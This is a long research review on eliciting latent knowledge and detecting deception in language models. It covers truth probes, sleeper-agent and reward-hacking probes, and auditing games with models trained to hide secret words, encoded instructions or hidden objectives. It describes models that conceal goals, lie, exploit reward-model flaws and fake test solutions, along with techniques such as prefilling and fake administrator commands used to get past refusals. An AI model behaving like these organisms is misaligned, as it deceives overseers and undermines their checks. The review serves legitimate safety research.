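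| Statement | Activations | Difference-in-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, geography | (0, 0) | −6 | −1 |
| True, geography | (2, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| False, chemistry | (4, 4) | 2 | −1 |
| True, chemistry | (6, 4) | 6 | 1 |

The true statements average $(4, 2)$ and the false ones $(2, 2)$, so difference-in-means gives $w=(2,0)$, and a boundary halfway between the averages gives $b=-6$. Logistic regression finds a $w$ that points along $(1,-1)$, and scaling $w$ to exactly $(1,-1)$ gives $b=-1$. Logistic regression classifies all four statements correctly, while difference-in-means gets two wrong.

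But difference-in-means has found the direction in which truth moves the activations, while logistic regression has found a direction that cancels out the topic, which may no longer matter on new data. For example, if the new statements are all about geography and long sentences raise the second activation by 4, difference-in-means ranks every true statement above every false one, an AUROC of 1, though it needs a new decision boundary. Logistic regression drops to 0.75 because it treats long sentences as false.

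In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on larger models, the two methods were about equally accurate on unfamiliar datasets, but they differed much more in how strongly their directions affected the model's answers.

### Probing models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the Alice-and-Bob models mainly to test probes, and EleutherAI later used them for anomaly detection. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models. Five datasets were arithmetic. The others covered capital cities, hemispheres, city populations, authors, science questions, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence implies another.

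Bob's mistakes follow a rule. On addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 45 = 78 true. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, and takes any sentence containing a word like "not" or "never" to be a contradiction. The researchers counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. Their measures of difficulty included the size of the smaller number in a sum and how badly a family of other models did on the question.

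A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same whenever Alice is in the prompt. They differ on Bob's prompts, where the model's output is wrong but the researchers know the correct answer.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour it closed:

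$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC against the correct answers on Bob's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. On hard questions the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, closing 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

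| Probe | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last token | 81% | 68% |
| Difference-in-means, last token | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference-in-means, contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS, which uses no labels | 66% | 54% |

Results varied considerably around these averages. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% on hemispheres and on sentiment but only 40% on science questions. For capitals and authors, the percentages mean little because the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes and the floor was close to the ceiling.

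The probes worked best in the middle layers. Early layers held little useful information, and in late layers some probes followed the model's output instead of the truth. A user with no answers to the hard questions needs a way to avoid those late layers. Mallen and colleagues test the probe at each layer on the kind of data it was trained on, then choose the earliest layer where its advantage over guessing is at least 95% of its advantage at the best layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for instance, they choose the first layer that reaches 0.88. All the figures in the table use this rule.

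EleutherAI's first anomaly detector, which had an average AUROC of 0.95, applied the Mahalanobis distance to a probe's scores from every layer. It was nearly perfect on most datasets, but weaker on the three where the model behaved much the same for both characters.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning barely changed the model's knowledge and mostly changed what the model did with it. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels with Bob in the prompt, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

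However, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts tended to keep predicting them on Alice's, where the model answers correctly. So these activations carry at least two sets of answers at once, and the labels determine which one a probe finds. How well this approach works therefore depends on whether people can label the easy cases without systematic mistakes.

### What the quirky models test

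Researchers can't directly measure whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones if they don't know the answers to the hard ones. With the quirky models, they know all the answers and withhold the hard ones from the probe. In the test, the model also stops telling the truth at the same time as the questions get harder, as might happen in a real failure. Recovering three quarters of the gap under those conditions is real evidence that honesty can carry over, and the share recovered tended to rise with the model's capability.

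Mallen and colleagues point out a limit to this evidence. The model answers Alice's easy questions correctly because it is tracking the truth. A human simulator wouldn't be tracking the truth even on easy questions, so the probe would have no examples of the truthful mechanism to learn from. The experiment also depends on a very clean switch, because a single name in the prompt determines whether the model errs.

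Varying the wording of the prompts on Mistral 7B lowered the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. Most of the drop came from the probes trained without labels. CCS fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

### The search for a general truth direction

Each quirky model had its own probe, trained on one kind of question. If a model's activations represented truth along the same direction for every kind of question, one probe could cover questions nobody had thought to label. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found encouraging evidence for such a direction, at least for simple factual statements.

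In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the probes were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

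The word "not" had caused earlier probes to fail, and Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They approximated the activations for a statement as

$$h\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true for ordinary statements but from true to false for negated ones.

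A difference-in-means probe that sees only ordinary statements learns the sum of the two, $w=2(t_G+t_P)$. For negated statements, the step from false to true is $2(t_G-t_P)$, so it changes the probe's score by

$$4(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=4\big(|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2\big).$$

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe is systematically wrong. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to separate $t_G$ from $t_P$. With this correction, Bürger and colleagues classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy. They found the same two directions in models from the Gemma and LLaMA families.

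*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way a model that only predicts text could develop a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so telling them apart helps predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. But the same pressure might equally produce a feature for what well-informed writers believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their uncontroversial statements.

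Another objection comes from logic. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth, and argues that no probe can capture truth in general. If a sentence states that the probe will score it as false, for example, the probe is wrong whichever score it gives. This rules out a probe that scores every sentence correctly, but it has little bearing on whether a probe can tell us if a diamond is in a room.

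### Probes for deception and cheating

Other probes look for misbehaviour instead of truth. Anthropic researchers built an early example for "sleeper agents" they had trained, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then pursue a harmful goal. They made the probe from generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet it predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99.

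A result that strong may be partly due to how the models were trained. Training a model to switch sharply between two modes could leave an unusually clear signal in its activations. Probes did much worse on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie and then checked for hidden beliefs.

Models that nobody has deliberately corrupted are therefore a more interesting test. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) did this in 50–96% of attempts across three benchmarks, under a broad definition that includes copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests.

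Goodfire took the difference in means on simple, artificial examples of code and found a direction that accompanies the cheating. To see what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most. One passage was about computers built to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast, and another was about an AI that hid information in an image so it could reconstruct the original later. The probes generalised well beyond their training examples and caught cases that a second language model missed when it read the first one's written reasoning. They also use little enough compute to run while a model works.

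This puts the easy-to-hard idea into practice by using simple examples with known labels to build a detector for complicated behaviour in much larger tasks. But the passages show that the direction responds to the subject of cheating wherever it comes up, so it might also activate when a model reads about a loophole and decides not to use it. The passages support Goodfire's claim that the models represent the concept, but they don't show that the signal influences the decision to cheat.

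### When a model plays someone else

A truth probe should give the same reading whatever persona the model adopts. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar from 1500. The models called 41–89% of the period's false beliefs true, up from 3–6% without the persona, and the truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these beliefs.

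Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a rather different conclusion. Their personas were historical figures such as Darwin, and they compared falsehoods the person would have accepted with ones he or she would have rejected. Darwin would have agreed that light travels through an invisible aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Fine-tuning a model to play such a figure changed its outputs much more than the probe's readings. When asked whether it was sure about the aether, a model playing Darwin largely withdrew the claim.

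The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a small shift towards what the persona would believe, and they measured it against the typical reading for a true statement, which is a demanding comparison. The layer also matters, because they trained their probe on plain text and applied it to chats, and on Llama this worked only in the deeper layers and did no better than chance in the shallow ones.

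Models with emergent misalignment did show large shifts in what they represent as true. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. False claims defending historical atrocities moved substantially towards "true" in these models, which also stood by their misaligned claims about half the time when challenged. If training can change what a model represents as true, a model that contradicts itself may have changed its belief instead of lying. A probe calibrated on the original model could also misread the retrained one.

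Probes for other traits have a similar weakness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait such as assertiveness has different directions under different personas. A probe trained on the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that character, which is when monitoring would be most useful.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

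Even an accurate probe may read a feature that the model doesn't use, and such a probe may fail on hard questions. If the model relies on a feature, training can help keep that feature accurate. Otherwise, the feature might match the truth only by coincidence in the easy data.

Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's own output, as long as it makes different mistakes. This is a fair point about combining sources of evidence, but people can compare those mistakes only on questions they can check, so the worry about questions they can't check remains.

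Causal tests change the activations and measure how the answer changes. One such test, steering, adds the probe's direction to $h$. In the two-activation example, adding the difference-in-means direction (2, 0) to the false geography statement's activations gives (2, 0), the same as the true statement's. Adding (1, −1) flips the logistic score from −1 to 1 but gives (1, −1), which matches none of the statements. Two probes can therefore both be accurate even if only one has a direction that turns a false statement's activations into a true one's.

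Marks and Tegmark tested this by steering false statements towards "true". They measured the effect as

$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}},$$

where $D$ is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Zero means that steering did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. If $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.32, the effect is $0.92/1.2$, or about 0.77.

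On LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the effect was 0.85 for difference-in-means, 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS, although the three were about equally accurate at classifying the statements. On the 70B model the gap was smaller, with effects of 0.81, 0.61 and 0.55 respectively.

A strong effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. On the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction for likely versus unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth. In the translation statements used for this test, true sentences were nearly always the likely ones, so pushing the model towards "likely" may have been enough to produce the effect.

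Mallen and colleagues ran a related test in which they reflected each activation across the average along the probe's direction. Difference-in-means directions again influenced the answer much more than logistic ones. But the influence was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalised best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the later layers may not have been able to handle such unfamiliar activations, which would make the test less informative for the middle layers.

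Patching avoids some of this because it copies activations the model actually produced. But it copies everything stored at that location, including the name of the city, so it can locate useful information without identifying which feature carries it.

Removing a direction tests whether the model relies on it. Ghosh removed the truth directions from the models playing the scholar, which reduced the persona's effect on their answers by only 0–13%. A probe at the position where the model writes its answer had readings that correlated with that answer at 0.82–0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The probe could therefore predict the answer well even though what it read had little influence on that answer.

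A weak effect from removing a direction is inconclusive, because the model may store the same information elsewhere. In the two-activation example, removing the logistic direction leaves the geography statements at (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), so a later layer could still separate the true statement from the false one using the first number. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes.

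The truth direction also shouldn't be expected always to control the answer. When a model lies, an ideal truth probe would read a feature that the answer doesn't follow. The model would have to use that feature for something else, such as predicting what happens next or choosing a plan. Ghosh's result is worrying because the probe's output changed with the persona, which an ideal probe's wouldn't, while the answer barely depended on the probe's direction.

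Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, propose to build a causal test into elicitation itself. Their method works in three stages:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, finds features that differ between the correct answer and the wrong ones. Patching selects the layer.
2. The method nudges each feature slightly up and down and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. It keeps the features whose effect is above a threshold.
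3. It adds the remaining features to the activations, weighted by their effects, and lets the model answer.

Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, 6.2 points above CCS, but the six results in their main comparison average 83.4%, 9.4 points above CCS. They also credit Mallen and colleagues with introducing the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which came from Christiano and colleagues, and CCS, which came from Burns and colleagues.

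A more basic problem is that the method as described needs the correct answer as an input. It chooses the features that make that answer more likely, then counts it as a success when the model gives that answer, so nobody could use it to learn something they didn't already know. It may not detect knowledge either, since a feature might make the model more likely to write "Paris" without encoding that Paris is the answer. Running the same search for a wrong answer would help settle this. If steering could produce the wrong answer just as easily, the causal score would be measuring how easily the model can be steered.

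## Recovering secrets planted in a model

A test of an elicitation method is fairer when whoever uses the method doesn't know the answer but whoever scores it does, as in an auditing game. Researchers train a model to use a fact but deny knowing it, and an auditor, either a person or another model, tries to discover the fact. The researchers then compare how often the auditor succeeds with and without the method.

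### Two early games

Anthropic set up one such game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. The model's secret objective was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score replies during training. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the training began with invented documents about 52 such flaws, such as high scores for recipes that contain chocolate or replies that recommend a film. Further training taught the model to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

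The researchers also sampled text that an assistant wouldn't normally write. The model revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who draws a hundred samples has about a 70% chance of getting at least one that is revealing ($1-0.988^{100}\approx0.70$), but still has to recognise it.

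These rates depend on how well the model has learned to conceal. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to withstand automated questioning, both kinds of sampling revealed almost nothing, even though the questioning had included neither. One internal feature did become active whenever the model exploited a flaw, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether an auditor would have worked out what it meant.

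A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors that can start fresh as often as researchers like. These auditors found the March objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents.

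The first secret-word models, from May 2025, concealed much less, only a single word each. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) based them on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. A more capable language model wrote conversations in which an assistant gives hints and a user guesses wrongly, so the word never appears. Cywiński and colleagues then fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on these conversations, with a different common noun for each copy. A copy has to work out its word to predict the hints well.

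| How the auditor looked for the word | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking for it | 0% |
| Trick prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer ("My secret word is...") at the beginning of a chat | 15% |
| Starting the model's answer after three rounds of the game | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, best five guesses | 75% |
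| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best five guesses | 55% |

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder, which both use the model's activations, did better than asking the model for its secret. But taking the top five guesses from each of ten attempts allows up to 50 guesses per model. Guessing the secret from the model's hints worked best, so this game hardly needed an elicitation method. Cywiński and colleagues gave that result little weight because they didn't expect it to carry over to a model that conceals something like an objective.

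### Three secrets

The same group's larger study has become the standard comparison of methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret:

| Secret | Base model | Examples that teach the secret | Examples that teach concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 |
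| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 |

The instructions are in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One instruction is to answer as a telegram, and the model follows it without revealing what it says. The gender models are trained on questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron the user needs each day, but the training data never states that gender. A model trained on female users recommends 18 mg and one trained on male users recommends 8 mg, but each answers that it can't determine the user's gender when asked.

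Before testing any methods, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the word models to choose any word and give a hint about it, gave the instruction model instructions it hadn't seen in training, and gave the gender models 400 two-option questions that only someone who knew the user's gender could answer. The trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret in the prompt. Without it, the original models did no better than chance or only slightly better. These results are better evidence of knowledge than a successful probe, because they show that the models use the secret.

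The auditor is a smaller language model than the one it investigates, since people may one day have to audit systems more capable than any model they trust. Gemma 3 4B guesses the word and the gender. Llama 3.1 8B guesses the instruction, because it can't decode Base64 by itself and so can't get the answer that way. The auditor is told what kind of secret to look for and is given one prompt, one reply and the method's output. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, and GPT-4 rates how close the best of the five is to the real instruction.

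The prompts fall into two sets, ordinary and direct. Ordinary prompts ask for a hint or everyday advice, so the reply may reveal something about the secret. Direct prompts demand the secret, often with a trick such as a fake administrator command, and the models usually refuse.

### Methods that work through the text

Most of the black-box methods try to put the model in a position where the likeliest next words are the secret.

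- Completing a started answer, also called prefilling. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. The model has no chance to begin with a refusal.
- Speaking as the user. The auditor supplies a reply in which the assistant declines to tell but says the user can surely guess, and then the start of the user's next message, such as "Yes, it's:". The model finishes the message. Concealment training mostly shapes what the model writes as the assistant, so it may not apply here.
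- Many examples. A prompt of about 8,000 tokens shows an assistant revealing one secret after another, then asks for the model's own.
- High-temperature sampling. This instead makes unlikely words more likely to appear, in case the secret is among them.

Fuzzing, or adding noise to the model's activations, also works by changing what the model writes, but it requires access to those activations. It replaces the activations $h$ at one layer with $h+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The hope is that the noise disrupts the model's tendency to conceal the secret more easily than its knowledge of the secret.

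### Methods that read a middle layer

The other white-box methods leave the reply alone and give the auditor a list of words or descriptions from inside the model.

The logit lens uses the fact that the last step of a language model converts activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It applies this step early, to the activations $h$ at a middle layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

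Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the activations, $W$ gives each token a score, and $\mathrm{softmax}$ turns the scores into probabilities. In one example, the model for "gold" has just described a metal that is also a colour. The most probable tokens at the middle layer include "gold", "golden" and the word for gold in several other languages, mixed with "sorry" and other words of apology.

A similar method skips the rescaling and the matrix $W$, and looks for the tokens whose input vectors are closest in direction to $h$. Applied to the encoded instructions, this method shows the model decoding the Base64 text as it reads. Where the code for "demonstrate" ends, that word stands out in the activations.

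A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of active features instead. Some features are active on almost any text and reveal nothing, so Cywiński and colleagues rank each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f)=\bar a_f\,\ln\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is its average activation at the chosen positions and $d_f$ is its density, the share of ordinary text on which it is active. A feature with an average activation of 2.0 and a density of 0.001 scores $2.0\times6.91\approx13.8$. One with an activation of 5.0 and a density of 0.5 scores only $5.0\times0.69\approx3.5$, even though it is more active. The auditor receives either short descriptions of the top features or the tokens most similar to them.

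The auditor also needs to know which tokens to examine. Cywiński and colleagues read the markers that open the assistant's turn to find the word, the encoded text to find the instruction, and words like "I" and "my" in the user's message to find the gender.

### What worked

The table gives results on direct prompts, rounded to whole numbers. The middle column is a similarity score out of 100, and guessing the gender at random would score 50%.

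| What the auditor received | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Started answer | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Speaking as the user | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| Many examples | 2% | 18 | 56% |
| High-temperature sampling | 2% | 23 | 60% |
| Added noise | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Similar tokens | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Autoencoder descriptions | 1% | 26 | 87% |
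| Autoencoder tokens | 3% | 42 | 61% |

Both completion-based methods almost solve two of the three games. They also need no access to activations, which outside auditors rarely get before a company releases a model. The added noise and high temperature helped mainly by making the replies less coherent, and the garbled text sometimes contained a clue such as a gendered emoji. Prompting with many examples might have worked better on a model that can read a longer prompt, since Gemma 2 9B can take only about 8,000 tokens.

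Cywiński and colleagues chose the settings for each method on a separate set of validation prompts. This is normal practice, but it requires knowing the secret. For the gender models, ten similar openings for the answer had success rates between 45% and 88% on those prompts. The wording doesn't make it obvious which would do best, so an auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't pick the best one in advance, although trying all ten and looking for agreement might help. The choice hardly mattered for the instruction, where every opening scored at least 98%.

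When its answer was already started, the model seldom refused to give the secret word, but it often gave a wrong one, such as "secret". Asking for the word in another language and then starting the answer worked much better, though asking in another language without starting the answer did not. Training had apparently suppressed just the English token for the word.

The white-box gains are smaller, but on direct prompts the auditor did better with every readout than with the transcript alone for all three secrets, though only barely for the word. On ordinary prompts, the word was much easier to guess. The auditor got it from the hints alone 42% of the time, and three of the four readouts raised this to about 85%. For the instruction, though, the logit lens and the autoencoder descriptions made the auditor slightly worse. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readouts from the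 original model, which had no planted secret, and success on the word fell to between 9% and 30%.

The paper concludes that lists of tokens generally help an auditor more than descriptions of features. In its gender results, however, descriptions did better, at 87% compared with 61% for the autoencoder's tokens. The 87% was partly due to the auditor first discarding every feature unrelated to gender, which it could do only because it knew what kind of secret to look for.

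### When there is nothing to read

A method that reads activations can find only what the model is computing at that moment, which may explain why the white-box methods did so well on hints and so badly on direct questions about the word. The model has to represent gold in its activations to write a hint about it, but it can refuse a direct question just by recognising that someone is asking for the secret. The word is still stored in the weights, but the model may never use it when computing the refusal.

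The other two secrets are less prone to this problem. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, and a direct question about it can lead the model to decode it. Words like "my" may activate what the model has learned about the user, even if it then declines to answer.

An auditor can therefore do better by giving the model a task that needs the secret, then reading its activations. The word may be readable even before the reply begins. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a trained network to describe activations in words. For one base model, the descriptions named the secret word at 21% of the positions in the user's message, compared with 15% in the assistant's reply. They almost never named another model's secret word, so they weren't just listing likely candidates.

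### Traces left by narrow training

In the first draft of the October paper, white-box methods did best in one of the three settings. The revised version reports that the draft made these methods look unrealistically good on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the word and gender models only on data about their secrets, which biased the models' activations towards those secrets in general, so an auditor could read the secret even when the model did not need it. When they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-related data, most of the white-box advantage on direct questions disappeared.

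Minder, Dumas and colleagues had shown how strong this effect can be in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of random web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

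$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average of}\ \big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big).$$

When this difference was translated into tokens, 20–80% of the top 20 were related to the fine-tuning data, even though the difference should contain little about the secret if the model brings it up only when relevant. Adding the difference to the activations also made the model write text much like the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the tokens were about cooking and the text turned into recipes.

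An AI auditor with these readouts asked each of 33 models at most five questions and identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An auditor with 50 questions and no readouts identified it in 39%. The auditor without readouts did well on the secret-word models, however, because their answers openly mention playing a guessing game.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the activations along $\bar\delta$ with those of the original model. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training data, but made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated data into the training set reduced the trace substantially, even with only one unrelated example for every ten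 about the subject, but some models then learned the planted facts less well.

The control in the October paper, a readout from the original model, could not detect this problem because it shows only that the signal came from fine-tuning, and the trace comes from fine-tuning too. The May 2025 figures for the logit lens and the autoencoder probably have the same flaw, since the models tested were trained only on the guessing game.

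Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped similar activations from 21 secret-word models and looked for groups that didn't exist in the base model. In 19 models, tokens decoded from the new groups had some connection to the secret word. However, persistent traces of narrow training could produce such groups, and Rumbelow already knew the words when judging the connections. Taylor and colleagues faced a similar problem in their sandbagging game, where several methods looked promising only after the auditors had learned which models were underperforming. They don't regard this as strong evidence that the methods would have won.

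Other researchers have used the secret-keeping models to compare white-box tools. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, found the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, then outperformed both the oracles and sparse autoencoders without any training. Their agent has a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text that produced it. It looks up the nearest matches to a new activation, guesses what they have in common, subtracts that concept and searches again. This suggests that much of the trained tools' usefulness comes from looking up similar examples.

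### Broader secrets and longer audits

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple. Each test uses a single reply, and a person or a capable model might extract the secret through a longer conversation, so these secrets may not require special methods. Every secret also comes from one round of fine-tuning. A secret that emerged over the many stages of ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model and be harder to read. Casademunt and colleagues avoid planted secrets by using models that their developers have censored.

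Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also planted secrets but varied them much more. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in total. An AI investigator could question each model at length before offering ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

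It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Letting it start the model's answer or speak as the user made almost no difference because it used these options badly, often starting the answer with words the model would have written anyway. When a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for each method and returned all the results, success rose to 51.6% for starting the answer, 53.2% for speaking as the user and 58.0% for continuing plain text.

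White-box tools did less well. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. For one kind of model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI policy. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs when it used started answers with the helper. Another model wrote fake solutions to pass software tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

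The way the secret was planted mattered even more than the tool. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been explicitly penalized for confessing. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a future model might come to hide something, so a method that works best on the easy models could still fail on such a model.

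## Simple honesty methods on dishonest and censored models

A method that works on one kind of planted secret may fail on another, so Anthropic researchers compared methods on 32 dishonest model organisms in five settings. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues published the results on the *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025 as *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. In three of the settings, the researchers had trained the models to lie. One of these three uses the models that follow an encoded instruction and deny it.

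Wang and colleagues studied two tasks. Honesty elicitation changes the prompt, the sampling or the weights so that the model answers more truthfully. Lie detection leaves the answer unchanged and classifies it by whether the model believed it.

The best single method for eliciting honesty was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of new papers. Adding prompts that encourage honesty raised the rate to 65%.

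For lie detection, asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not had an AUROC of 0.82. Using an honesty-tuned model as the judge raised this to 0.88. Truth probes, steering towards honesty, added noise and a separately trained honest persona all did worse than plain prompting and fine-tuning. These scores measure lie detection only if the models knew they were lying, and Cooney and colleagues later found that models trained to lie often don't know this.

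### What honesty fine-tuning trains

Many of the training examples start with hidden instructions to deceive. One set of instructions describes a veteran mechanic who plays down every dangerous fault in a car. In the "goals" version of the data, the user asks whether the assistant has any deceptive goals, and the assistant discloses its instructions. In the "follow-up" version, the user reports grinding brakes and a soft pedal, and the assistant replies that there is no hurry. When the user asks whether that was honest, the assistant admits it was not and tells the user to get the brakes inspected.

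Training applies only to the last reply. If $c$ is everything that comes before it, including the earlier lie, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the honest reply, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The lie about the brakes is part of $c$, so the model learns to write an admission after a lie without learning to write the lie itself.

The examples leave out the secrets used in testing. Otherwise, the model could learn the secrets during training, and a correct answer afterwards wouldn't be evidence that it knew them before. An auditor in a real case couldn't write examples containing the secrets anyway. Training a model to stop lying about brakes is meant to make it lie less about everything else too, but this requires training on situations where the model would otherwise have lied. If it already says elephants are larger than mice, there is no dishonesty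 to correct on that question.

### Censorship as a test nobody built

Casademunt and colleagues chose censored Chinese models because nobody had made them dishonest for an experiment. Models that researchers train to conceal something can carry traces of that narrow training, and their concealment may be unlike anything in a released model.

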